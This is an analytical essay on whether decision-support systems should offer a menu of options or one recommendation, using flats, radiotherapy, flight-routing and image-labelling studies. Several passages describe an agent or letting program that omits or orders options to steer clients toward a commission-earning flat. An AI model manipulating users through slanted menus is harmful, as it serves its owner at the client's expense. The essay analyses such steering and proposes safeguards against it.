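An agent who keeps a dominated flat on the menu for a good reason could still create a decoy by accident. The quiet flat, x6, is slightly worse than x1 on closeness and space, but x4 does not dominate it. If the table leaves out noise, adding x6 may make x1 look better. The agent should say that x6 is quiet, because otherwise the client has no reason to consider it.

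The effect may matter much more to a seller than to the client. Suppose the decoy for x4 leads clients to take x4 instead of x1 whenever doing so lowers their utility by less than 0.1, and every value of w1 is equally likely. The share of clients who take x4 rises from 49% to 56%, but average utility across all clients falls by only about 0.004, because those who switch were nearly indifferent. An agent who earned a commission on x4 would make about 15% more sales of it.

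Filtering doesn't prevent a related effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. On a menu of x1, x2 and x4, the middle flat is x2. A client with w1 = 0.9 who takes it as a safe compromise loses 0.07.

### The order of the list

Order can also affect which options people notice. The US National Bureau of Economic Research used to email its new working papers to subscribers in an order unrelated to their quality. Feenberg and colleagues found that the paper listed first received about 30% more views, downloads and citations. Ursu studied hotel searches on Expedia in which some visitors saw the results in random order. Hotels near the top attracted more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it.

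Ursu's result suggests that order matters mainly because it affects which options people look at. If so, it should matter less on a menu of three flats, where the client can easily read every entry, than on a page of fifty hotels. It could still matter if she is in a hurry. Suppose the agent offers x1, x2 and x4, and one client in five takes the first flat without reading further. The menu is then worth 0.653 on average with x2 first and 0.643 with x4 first. A well-meaning agent should therefore put the best single option first, since clients who stop reading early will take it.

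### The power to set the agenda

The person who draws up a menu can gain a lot by choosing what to leave out. Romer and Rosenthal studied this in 1978 for votes on public spending. In their *agenda-setter model*, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level. The outcome depends on the median voter, whose preferred budget is in the middle when all the voters' preferred budgets are ranked by size.

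Suppose this voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes being over or under that figure by the same amount equally. If the fallback is 60, it misses her ideal by 40, so she will accept anything up to 140. The official proposes 140, or very slightly less, and she votes for it. In general, if her ideal is v and the fallback q is lower, the official can obtain

2v − q.

The official can get a budget of only 110 when the fallback is 90, but can get 180 when the fallback is 20. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the further the official can move spending from what she wants. If she could choose from a full menu of budgets, she would take 100 whatever the fallback was.

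This result assumes that the official knows what the voter wants and that the voter cannot expect another proposal. If she thought that rejecting 140 would bring an offer of 110, she would have good reason to vote no.

A letting agent can use the same power. Suppose his client's w1 is 0.3, staying in her present flat is worth 0.400 to her, and he earns the largest commission on x2. She values x2 at 0.410, so she will take it if he offers only that flat. If she insists on a choice, he can show her x2, x4 and x5. She values x4 at 0.300 and x5 at 0.360, so she still picks x2. He described all three flats accurately and she chose the best of them, but she gains only 0.010 over staying where she is and ends up 0.171 worse off than if he had included x1.

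The agent can also steer clients without knowing their individual weights. If every value of w1 is equally likely and he shows all five flats, 20% of clients take x2. If he leaves out only x4, 53% take x2. Clients' average utility falls only from 0.684 to 0.668, so few are likely to complain.

The menu alone may not reveal that the agent acted out of self-interest. The greedy method described earlier involves no commission, but it also leaves out x4 when it can show only two flats, because it picks x1 and x2. That pair is worth 0.662, slightly less than the agent's slanted menu of four. To tell self-interest from an honest shortcut, an auditor would need the full list of flats and the rule the agent used. She could then calculate that clients limited to the agent's four flats might lose up to 0.1, while a different four would have caused no client any loss.

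Omissions can also distort what a recommender learns. A client who picks x2 when x4 is missing reveals only that her w1 is above about 0.466. A program that treats x2 as her favourite of all five flats will also set her w1 below 2/3, and may then stop showing her x4 even after the agent has left.

### Safeguards

One remedy is for the agent to list what he left out and why. With the dominance and potential-optimality tests, he can give reasons that another person can check. For x5, he can say that, whatever the client's weight, either x1 or x2 is better for her by at least 0.13. He can't truthfully say anything similar about x4, because it is the best flat for anyone who cares more than twice as much about closeness as about space. If he omitted x4, he would have to disclose this, and a client with those preferences would know to ask for it.

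Support for such lists comes mostly from this kind of argument, not from experiments with slanted menus. The lists also have gaps. The agent may never have recorded a competing landlord's flat, and his reasons cover only the features he has measured, so he could dismiss x6 without mentioning that it is quiet.

Disclosing that the agent earns a commission would be easier, but may do little good. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Unlike a list of omissions, disclosing the commission also would not tell the client which flat is missing.

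Letting the client ask for more options reduces the agenda-setter's power. If the agent must answer honestly, her alternative to his menu becomes the best of the remaining flats, less the effort of asking, instead of her present flat. The right to ask helps only if she suspects that a better flat exists. A client with w1 = 0.9 who sees x2, worth 0.830 to her, may be satisfied and never learn that x4 is worth 0.900. The list of omissions and the right to ask therefore work better together.

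The evidence for offering a short menu first, with more options on request, is indirect, because neither the Alibaba experiment nor the charity experiment tested that combination. In the Alibaba experiment, much of the harm from longer messages came from people who never began to look, which favours starting with a short menu. The charity experiment suggests that some people want a wider choice.

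Randomising the order prevents the agent from always putting his favourite first. In the example where one client in five takes whichever of x1, x2 and x4 is listed first, a random order is worth 0.647 on average, compared with 0.643 when the agent promotes x4 and 0.653 when an honest agent starts with x2. Randomising therefore makes sense when the client has reason to distrust the ranking. The studies of emails and hotels show that position affects attention. A random order spreads that attention more evenly across the options, but it doesn't make anyone read further.

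Varying the order of the options also makes the resulting choices easier to interpret. In the Alibaba messages, the product the shopper had asked about always came first, so a click on it could reflect either its position or her existing interest. A recommender that varies the order can estimate how many clicks come from position alone and avoid mistaking them for preferences. But changing the order doesn't help the client find a flat that the agent has left off the menu.

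## What happened when menus were compared with single recommendations?

The argument for showing x1 and x4 instead of naming x2 assumes that the client knows her own preference weight and the agent doesn't. Many experiments on advice study uncertainty about facts instead. For example, a person labeling a photograph is looking for the one right label, whatever her tastes, so a menu of labels helps her only if she can see something the program has missed. Results about uncertain facts may not hold for uncertain preferences, so it matters which kind of uncertainty each experiment studied.

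### Choosing a radiotherapy plan

A radiotherapy plan has to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it, and these aims often conflict. In conventional planning, a planner sets dose targets, runs an optimisation program, inspects the result, then adjusts the targets and reruns the program. According to *Three IMRT advanced planning tools*, these adjustments take a lot of time and the outcome depends heavily on the planner's skill. The physician then receives a single plan. In *multicriteria optimisation*, the program computes a range of Pareto-optimal plans, and a person moves among them to find the best balance. The uncertainty is mostly about preferences, because the program can calculate the doses in every plan but not how uneven a tumour dose a physician would accept to protect a kidney.

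*Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* compares plans made with and without multicriteria optimization for the same patients with gastric cancer. The median active planning time was 37.3 minutes with it and 90.8 minutes without it. Both methods produced clinically acceptable plans for every patient. The multicriteria plans spared healthy tissue better, but their dose to the target was less even. The hottest 2% of the target received at least 53.9 gray (the unit of radiation dose), compared with 52.9 in the other plans, and the coldest 2% received at most 49.1, compared with 49.7. Which kind of plan is better therefore depends on how much a physician values sparing healthy tissue relative to giving the target an even dose.

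In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had novice planners use multicriteria optimisation to make plans for 20 patients with head and neck cancer who already had conventional plans. Two expert oncologists rated both sets on ten questions without knowing which method had produced which plan. Kierkels and colleagues conclude that multicriteria optimisation lets novices make high-quality plans efficiently. But the novices and the conventional planners used different software, so a better optimiser could account for part of the result. The novices also chose the plans themselves, although the physicians' preferences are the ones that count.

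In the pilot study *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians themselves chose among treatment plans for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. These patients' original plans had also come from multicriteria optimisation, so the study is much better evidence about who should choose among the plans than about whether a range of plans is better than one.

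Automation can also save time without offering a choice. *Knowledge-based planning* uses earlier patients' plans to predict what a good plan for a new patient should achieve, and produces one plan. In *Dosimetry and efficiency comparison of knowledge-based and manual planning*, a study of radiation to the brain and spine, manual planning took 678 minutes in total. Knowledge-based planning took 228 minutes if the planner left the program's plan as it was and 308 if the planner refined it by hand, savings of 66% and 55%. Multicriteria optimisation saved about 59% in gastric cancer. The studies covered different cancers, and one measured total time while the other measured active planning time, so we can't tell from these figures which approach is faster. But because producing a single plan automatically also saved a lot of time, a large saving over manual planning is not evidence for a menu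 in particular.

The two approaches can also work together. In *Effectiveness of Multi-Criteria Optimization-based Trade-Off exploration in combination with RapidPlan* (2018), Miguel-Chumacero, Currie and colleagues combined them in three ways for 20 head and neck plans and compared the results with plans made by each tool alone.

### When the computer suggests a poor route

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots had to reroute flights around storms. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) published the same study as *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. A report with almost the same title, by Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan routes from the ground. The figures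 here are for the pilots.

Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

- *Sketching*: the pilot drew routes on a map, and the program worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
- *On request*: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- *Automatic*: the program had both of these functions, and also suggested a route before the pilot began.

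All the pilots could reject the program's routes and draw their own. They worked through the same four problems in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group did what the left-hand column describes.

| Problem and behaviour | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Examined more than one new route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Took a slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
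| 3. Took a risky eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Took a faster route that passed north of a storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first three problems, the uncertainty was mainly about facts, such as where the storms would go. In the second problem, the program's northern route was a good one, since headwinds made the southern routes use about 3% more fuel and take about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who had to draw their own routes never looked at the wind map, so a suggestion would have helped them.

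In the third problem, the program suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. It had treated the forecast as certain, although the storms could easily grow and close the gap. Smith and colleagues picked this problem because the suggestion was poor, so the experiment can't show how often such suggestions would occur in practice. Four of the ten pilots accepted the route when the program proposed it unasked, compared with one of the ten in the sketching group. This difference rests on only five pilots, and if they had been divided at random between the two groups, the split would have been at least this uneven about 30% of the time.

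Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group examined routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group, so most did not accept the suggestion without looking further. Several worked out a western route but rejected it because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then fell back on the eastern route without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

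Pilots who drew their own routes sometimes still made bad decisions. The one who arrived at the eastern route by himself chose waypoints one at a time and never compared whole routes. Another flew all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than on the western route.

The route the program recommended also depended on the limits it was given. It returned the eastern route when the limits ruled out all turbulence and rain, and the much better western route when they allowed light turbulence and light rain. Smith and colleagues suggest that a program could show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, and let the pilot compare them. They did not test this two-option menu.

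A menu with no favourite might not have prevented the mistakes in the third problem. At least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who took the eastern route had already examined a route on the other side. The menu would have removed the suggestion they fell back on, but they might still have rejected the western route because of one fault. Smith and colleagues also warn that pilots may fixate on the routes they are shown and overlook a better one.

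The fourth problem is most like the flats. The northern route saved time and about 2% of the fuel, while a southern one stayed further from an isolated storm. In each of the groups without an automatic suggestion, five pilots went north, four went south and one kept to the original route. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pilots disagreed about the weather or about how much safety mattered, and saw no objective way to say who was right. If the pilots differed in what they valued, any single suggestion would suit only some of them. In the automatic group, seven pilots took the suggested northern route, only two more than in each of the other groups, which is weak evidence that the suggestion swayed anyone.

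### Shortlists when there is one right answer

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people recruited online to assign a photograph to one of 16 categories, such as animals, vehicles and household objects, so the uncertainty was entirely about facts. An image classifier first produced a shortlist of categories. In the *strict* version, participants had to choose from the shortlist. In the *lenient* version, they were encouraged to do so but could also select "Other" and pick any category.

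The researchers built each shortlist by *conformal prediction*, which controls how often a list leaves out the right answer:

1. Take a set of images whose categories are known (120 in this study).
2. Score each image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right category.
3. Find the threshold that a chosen share of these scores, 1 − α, does not exceed.
4. For a new image, list every category whose score is no higher than the threshold.

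If the threshold is 0.8 and the classifier gives a new image a 60% chance of being a dog, 25% a cat and 10% a bear, the scores are 0.4, 0.75 and 0.9, so the list contains only dog and cat. Lists built this way include the right category for about 1 − α of all images. With a smaller α, the lists miss the right category less often but are longer.

In the strict version, a person can be right only if the list contains the right category. Her accuracy is therefore

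(1 − α) · (her accuracy when the right category is on the list).

People working alone labelled 76.0% of the images correctly, and the classifier alone labelled 84.8%. With α at 0.05, people need to be right on 80% of the images whose lists contain the answer to match their unaided accuracy, and on about 89% to match the classifier. Participants were more accurate with shorter lists that still contained the right category, except on very easy images.

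People did better with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive value of α. The lenient version lets them choose "Other" when the list omits the right answer, but if α is 0.05, that happens for only one image in twenty, and they can misuse the option on the remaining nineteen. Suppose "Other" lets them correct half of the list's omissions, which raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. They lose all of that gain if they wrongly leave the list on 2.6% of the images where it includes the right answer.

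The strict version improves average accuracy, but it prevents some people from giving a right answer they would have given unaided, because the list omits it. An average gain may not satisfy a patient whose doctor had the right diagnosis in mind but could not enter it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with this kind of harm. If people were as accurate on the omitted cases as they are overall, then with α at 0.05 the list would prevent a correct answer for about 3.8% of all images.

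The experiment also doesn't show that a letting agent should refuse to show more flats when a client asks, because the client knows more than the agent about her own preferences. The participants in the experiment were worse at the task than the classifier and had no special knowledge of what the photographs showed. If the client asks for a flat even closer to work than x2, her request is good evidence that x4 belongs on the menu.

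### Narrowing the choice at every step

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player chose one burning tile to put out while the fire spread at random from the others. Every player had the same goal, to save as many tiles as possible, so the uncertainty was again about facts, in this case how the fire would spread.

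A trained program scored each possible action, scaling the scores so that the best was 1 and the worst 0. It also added a small random amount to every score except the best. The player could choose any action whose score was within ε of the best. With scores of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0 and an ε of 0.1, for example, the player could choose either of the first two actions. This is like the slack used in modelling to generate alternatives, but it applies afresh at each step. Players could choose freely when ε was 1, and almost always had to do what the program would have done when ε was 0.

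The game therefore covered the whole range from following a single option to choosing without help. Players did best at an ε of about 0.1, where their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of players choosing freely and 2.31% higher than that of the program playing alone. The reward was roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so if the program lost 40 tiles, players with its shortlist would lose about 39. Players with the shortlist did slightly better than the program even though the program was much better at the game than unaided players.

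Some gain is likely when researchers can choose the best value of ε, because the range includes both free choice and the program's own choice, so the best setting can't be worse on average than either. Picking the highest result from about 40 settings can also exaggerate the gain, because some will score higher by chance. But players with shortlists did better than the program at several settings, and a test that pooled results for ε from 0.08 to 0.12 found a significant difference. Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy game and note that the results may not carry over to other decisions. They also used the same ε at every step, although a longer list might help in some situations and a shorter one in others.

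Both experiments suggest that a system can set the length of a menu by trying different lengths and measuring how well people do. The earlier methods often left the length to the agent's judgement. In the image task, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumed that a person who picks the right category from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. Each answer then gives information about many settings, so about seven answers can be as informative as 120 without the assumption. In the fire game, performance changed smoothly with ε, so the program could test a few widely spaced values and then concentrate on the most promising ranges.

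These methods require feedback on each decision. The researchers had it because they knew what every photograph showed and how many trees had burned. A letting agent knows which flat his client took, but not whether another would have suited her better, so he can't use these methods to tune the length of his menus.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a different alternative to the single recommendation, which he calls *evaluative AI*. Decision support programs often give an answer and then explain it. Miller would instead have the program set out evidence for and against each hypothesis and leave the decision to the person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which applies the idea to images of skin cancer, gives two reasons for the change: people may distrust a program that tells them what to do, or rely on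 it too much.

One way to measure evidence is by its *weight*. For a piece of evidence e and a hypothesis h, this is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

If an irregular edge is three times as common in melanomas as in other skin marks, it counts in favour of melanoma with a weight of log 3. A feature a third as common in melanomas counts against it by the same amount. The doctor sees both and can judge whether the program has missed anything.

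Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach on people making decisions about facts. One group received evidence for and against the hypotheses, another received recommendations, and a third received explanations without a recommendation. The evidence group made more accurate decisions and relied less on the program than either of the other groups, but was slightly more likely than the recommendation group to underuse correct help. Of the experiments on uncertain facts described here, this one most directly compares evaluated options with a recommendation that people could reject.

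Weighing evidence also takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer the easier method, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best when people must make decisions at scale. The flight experiment supports part of his case, since pilots who were shown a suggestion thought less about errors in the forecast. It also suggests that evidence alone won't prevent mistakes, because pilots in every group saw the turbulence forecasts and some gave them too much weight.

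The same presentation suits uncertain preferences well, and the agent doesn't need to know the client's weights to use it. He can tell her that x4 is better than x1 by 0.65 on closeness and worse by 0.68 on space, whatever the value of w1. But the client has to supply the weights before he can add up the points for and against, whereas in a question of fact the weights of evidence help to show which hypothesis is probably true.

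### The missing comparison

The table lists what each group of experiments compared and measured. It includes the earlier Alibaba experiment, in which shoppers received messages showing one to four products.

| Setting | Main uncertainty | What the researchers compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Preferences | A range of plans with conventional planning | Time, doses, blind ratings |
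| Flight planning | Facts, with some preferences | Different amounts of help in finding a route | Routes examined and chosen |
| Image labels | Facts | Strict shortlists with lenient ones | Accuracy |
| Fire game | Facts | Shortlists with free choice and with the program alone | Tiles lost |
| Evidence for and against | Facts | Evidence with recommendations | Accuracy and reliance |
| Alibaba messages | Preferences | One product with two, three or four | Purchases |

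The experiments on facts give fairly good evidence that people can add something to a program's judgement when it limits or organises their options without making the final choice. They don't show how much a person gains when the program is unsure only of her tastes. The radiotherapy studies come closer to showing this, but in them the person moves through a wide range of plans, and the software often differs as well. The Alibaba experiment compared single recommendations with short menus, but it measured purchases, not how well people chose.

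None of these experiments gave one group the option with the highest expected utility and another group a short menu built from the same belief, let both groups decline, and then measured regret. In the earlier calculation, showing x1 and x4 was better than naming x2 only if clients picked the worse flat less than about 37% of the time. An agent can't determine whether real clients choose that well from error rates in labelling photographs or fighting imaginary fires.

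Regret is hard to measure because only the client can say what an option is worth to her. An experimenter could instead assign the preferences, for example by paying each participant a stated amount for closeness and another for space, and then calculate the regret from every choice exactly. But participants would be told how much to value each feature, so the experiment would test how well people compare flats, not whether they know what they want.

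## What is gained and lost when the system makes the choice itself?

The experiments don't establish how much a short menu helps real clients, but an agent can still calculate how well a client would have to choose for a menu to be worth showing. The alternative to a menu is *full automation*, in which the system selects one option and carries it out without asking the client. There are also several arrangements between these two.

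### Degrees of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table shows their ten-level scale of automation in the form that later writers usually quote. The last column applies the scale to the five flats. It assumes that every value of w1 is equally likely, that the client makes no mistakes and finds choosing effortless, and that staying in her present flat is worth 0.400 to her whatever the value of w1.

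| Level | What the computer does | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Depends on what she finds |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | 0.684 |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | 0.674 (x1 and x4) |
| 4 | Suggests one | 0.579 (x2) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if she approves | 0.579 |
| 6 | Carries it out unless she objects within a set time | 0.550 to 0.579 |
| 7 | Acts, then tells her | 0.550 |
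| 8 | Acts, and tells her if she asks | 0.550 |
| 9 | Acts, and tells her if it decides to | 0.550 |
| 10 | Acts and ignores her | 0.550 |

A short menu is at level 3, but a suggestion the client can turn down also gives her two options, x2 and her present flat. She turns x2 down if her w1 is below about 0.286, and being able to do so adds 0.029 to her average utility. At level 6 she loses some of that gain if she misses the deadline. The largest drop, 0.095, comes between levels 3 and 4, where the computer stops showing her alternatives. The last four levels differ only in what she hears afterwards, which matters if she can still undo the choice or correct the next one.

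In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A letting program could find flats, calculate which to show and draw up the lease, but leave the choice of flat to the client.

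They also point out that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace it. They would judge a design first by its effects on users' workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. A client who has let a program choose for years may find it harder to tell when it has chosen badly. If so, the right to object at level 6 will be less useful to her than the table suggests.

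### The break-even

Showing x1 and x4 gains 0.124 over taking x2 automatically. If the client picks the worse of the two flats, she loses 0.333 on average compared with picking the better one. Let e be the chance that she makes this mistake, whatever her weight, and c the utility that choosing costs her in time and effort. The menu is better than automatic choice when

0.124 − 0.333e − c > 0.

The earlier limit of 0.124 for effort assumes she makes no mistakes, and the limit of about 37% for mistakes assumes choosing takes no effort. In practice, mistakes and effort both reduce the same margin, so if she is wrong 20% of the time, the effort can be no more than 0.057. The margin is also smaller when the alternative is a suggestion she can refuse. If she always knows when to refuse, the limits fall to 0.095 for effort and about 29% for mistakes.

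Viappiani and Boutilier note that if users choose correctly, there is never a reason to show fewer options than the maximum, unless a longer list has a drawback such as the attention it takes. Once the agent knows the client fairly well, whether to show a menu at all depends on that drawback. The table shows what happens as the agent's belief narrows around 0.5, with every weight in the range equally likely. Taking x2 automatically is worth 0.550 in every row.

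| Range of w1 | Gain from x1 and x4 | Mistakes it can bear | Gain from x1 and x2 | Mistakes it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.124 | 37% | 0.112 | 43% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.091 | 34% | 0.086 | 42% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.057 | 29% | 0.061 | 39% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.024 | 18% | 0.035 | 33% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.009 | None | 0.011 | 20% |

Both margins shrink for each pair, but they shrink less for the pair that includes x2. By the last row, showing x1 and x4 is worse than taking x2 even if the client never makes a mistake, because x2 suits most of the clients who are still possible. An agent who has learned a lot about a client should therefore try changing the options on the menu before deciding not to offer one. Showing x1 and x2 still gains 0.011 in the last row, though a little effort would cancel that gain. Once the range lies between 0.466 and 2/3, no menu can improve on x2.

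The client's answer to one question can remove most of the advantage of offering two options instead of one. If she says that closeness matters at least as much as space, and every w1 from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, the best pair, x2 and x4, gains only 0.008 over x4 alone.

An agent that has only limits on w1 can use regret to decide when to stop asking questions. Viappiani and Boutilier describe programs that ask questions until the minimax regret falls below a threshold, further questions become too burdensome, or the user ends the process. With a threshold of 0.05, a program could choose x2 on its own once the answers had narrowed w1 to between about 0.417 and 0.833. That range is fairly wide, but x2 is never much worse than the best flat within it.

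### Acting, asking or offering

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a program should act without being told to. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that she wants to check her calendar or arrange a meeting. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of which called for a calendar. Depending on the probability, it does nothing, asks whether she wants help, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment for her to correct.

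Let p be the probability that she wants the service. Let b be the utility she gains if the program acts when she wants it to, and a the utility she loses if it acts when she doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when p · b is greater than (1 − p) · a, so the threshold is

p* = a / (a + b).

Asking is a third option, with its own utility in each case. Horvitz measures utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures in this table are invented to show how the thresholds work.

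| What the program does | She wants the calendar | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Asks | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Opens it | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the program could only act or do nothing, it should act when p is above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If it can also ask, it should do nothing when p is below 33%, ask when p is between 33% and 78%, and act when p is above 78%. Asking is most useful near 56%, where acting and doing nothing are equally good.

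The thresholds depend on how busy the user is as well as on the message. If she is busy and a question makes the outcome a further 0.1 worse for her whether or not she wants help, asking is never the best option, and the program should go back to the single threshold of 56%. Horvitz therefore wants programs to take account of the user's attention and to consider waiting until an interruption would distract her less. LookOut also limits the disruption from badly timed questions by withdrawing them if she doesn't answer. How long it waits depends on how likely she is to want help.

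The harm done by a wrong action matters just as much. A user can close an unwanted calendar in a second, so LookOut can reasonably act on a guess. If an unwanted action left her with a utility of 0 instead of 0.50, the program would need to be about 89% sure before acting without asking. A lease is hard to undo, so an agent needs stronger evidence before signing one for a client than before booking her a viewing.

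Horvitz also recommends that a program do less when it is less certain, if that lets it do the task correctly. When LookOut can't work out the day of a meeting, it shows the user the whole week instead of guessing, and she picks the day from what is in effect a menu of seven. This takes her one more step than a correct guess would, but she doesn't have to notice and correct a wrong one.

The agent with five flats can likewise act, ask or offer. If every value of w1 is equally likely, taking x2 is worth 0.550. Asking her whether closeness or space matters more, then taking x4 or x1 depending on her answer, is worth 0.674 minus the effort of answering. Showing her x1 and x4 is also worth 0.674, minus the effort of comparing them.

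Whether to ask about her priorities or offer her several flats therefore depends on things the calculation leaves out. A question about priorities may take less time to answer, but her idea of what "matters more" means may not match his scale. When she sees actual flats, she can notice something he never recorded, such as traffic noise. With an automatic choice, she has no chance to notice it until she has moved in.

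### Small stakes, short deadlines and repeated choices

The gain from choosing well grows with the stakes, while the effort of choosing between two options changes little. Suppose a unit of utility is worth £5,000 to the renter. Showing her x1 and x4 then gains her about £620 compared with taking x2, which would pay for more than 50 hours of her time at £12 an hour. If the same figures described phone cables, with a unit worth £5, the gain would be 62p, or about three minutes of her time. If the menu of cables took five minutes to read, she would be better off with a program that ordered one for her.

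This problem gets worse as the number of decisions grows. A dispatcher who spent three minutes choosing a route for each of 1,000 parcels would need 50 hours for one day's deliveries. He can choose the rule the program follows, or examine the few parcels with the most at stake, but he can't choose every route.

The options can also disappear while the system waits for a choice. If somebody else might rent both flats while the client is deciding, leaving her with her present flat at 0.400, the menu is better than taking x2 at once only if that risk is below about 45%. In most housing markets, the risk from taking an evening to decide is lower than that. When a car has to brake for an obstacle, waiting for its driver to choose is far riskier, so any choice about how it should brake has to be made beforehand.

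These arguments favour automation for each separate decision, but not necessarily for the first of a series. Suppose a navigation program faces the same choice every morning, with routes that have the same utilities as the flats, and the driver's weight stays the same. If it takes x2 every time without asking, ten journeys have a total expected utility of 5.50. If it shows her x1 and x4 on the first morning and repeats her choice, the total is 6.74. The menu is therefore worthwhile as long as making that one choice reduces her utility by less than 1.24, ten times the limit for a single decision. Viappiani and Boutilier's equivalence result supports this approach, because whatever she picks from the best menu is also the best recommendation the program can make after learning her choice.

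A program that always takes x2 never gets this information. If the driver accepts the route because changing it is a nuisance, the program may count her silence as approval. Viappiani and Boutilier say that accurate knowledge of preferences becomes more pressing as recommenders begin to act for their users. Automation also removes one way of getting that knowledge, so a program that acts alone should still offer a choice now and then, especially when it is very uncertain about the driver's preferences or her circumstances have changed. A mistake on the first morning also lasts beyond that journey, which is another reason to ask again.

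### When the informed party has other aims

A client choosing her own flat knows how she weighs the trade-offs and wants to choose accordingly. The agent has no good reason to restrict her options except to save her effort and prevent mistakes. Economists study a harder case, the *delegation problem*, in which one person knows more about a decision, another sets the limits on it, and they want somewhat different things.

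Suppose a firm pays for flats for the staff it relocates. Each employee needs an amount of space s, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The firm wants the flat's size to equal s, but only the employee knows s, and she wants b more than she needs. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the flat's size and s.

If the firm chooses without her, its best choice is a size of 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she chooses freely, every flat is too big by b and the loss is b². Letting her choose is better for the firm as long as b is below about 0.29. When b is 0.2, for example, the loss is 0.040, about half the loss when the firm chooses without her.

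The firm can do better still by letting her choose any flat up to a maximum size. The best maximum is 1 − b, which gives an average loss of

b² − (4/3)b³.

When b is 0.2, the maximum is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.029. An employee who needs less than 0.6 still takes 0.2 more than she needs. One who needs between 0.6 and 0.8 takes a flat that is too big by less than 0.2, and one who needs more than 0.8 gets a flat that is slightly too small. The best maximum falls as the firm's and the employee's aims move apart. When b reaches 0.5, the maximum is 0.5 and every employee takes exactly that, so the firm no longer gains anything by letting her choose.

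The roles are reversed when a program has learned the client's preferences and chooses for her, and it may make sense for her to restrict its options. For example, a letting program might have learned her exact weight but take x2 whenever it can, because its owner earns a commission on that flat. If every w1 is equally likely, this is worth 0.550 to her. If she forbids x2 and the owner has no interest in which of the other flats she gets, the program takes the one that suits her best. That is worth 0.680, close to the 0.684 she would get from a perfect choice among all five.

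A client gains by forbidding x2, even though it is the best flat for 20% of clients. Those clients lose at most 0.047, while many of the others gain far more because there is no longer an incentive to neglect them. With the slanted menu, by contrast, an agent profited by leaving out x4. A client can restrict the program this way only if she knows which option its owner favours. If she doesn't, a menu gives her some protection, since she can reject x2 when the menu includes a better flat.

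### Groups that need one answer

A menu is valuable because different clients can choose different flats, but two people who are going to live together must share one. Suppose their weights on closeness are 0.1 and 0.9. The best menu for a single client of unknown weight offers x1 and x4, either of which would give the pair an average utility of at most 0.515. That menu leaves out the compromise, x2, which would give them 0.550, the highest average of any flat, although each of them likes another flat better.

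Group decisions are one of the better arguments for having a system name a single option. Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, argues that a project needs one design its participants can act on, while a Pareto set leaves them to negotiate or filter the options further. The same problem arose in Longyearbyen, where 126 residents designed energy systems but the town can build only one.

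*Ordering Is Not Deciding*, which Wolfert co-wrote, goes further and argues that Pareto filtering may discard the best design before anyone's preferences are considered. It tests this on six invented problems with two features and one or two people. The filter can either maximise or minimise each feature, which gives four versions of it. In three of the six problems, all four versions discard the design with the highest combined preference.

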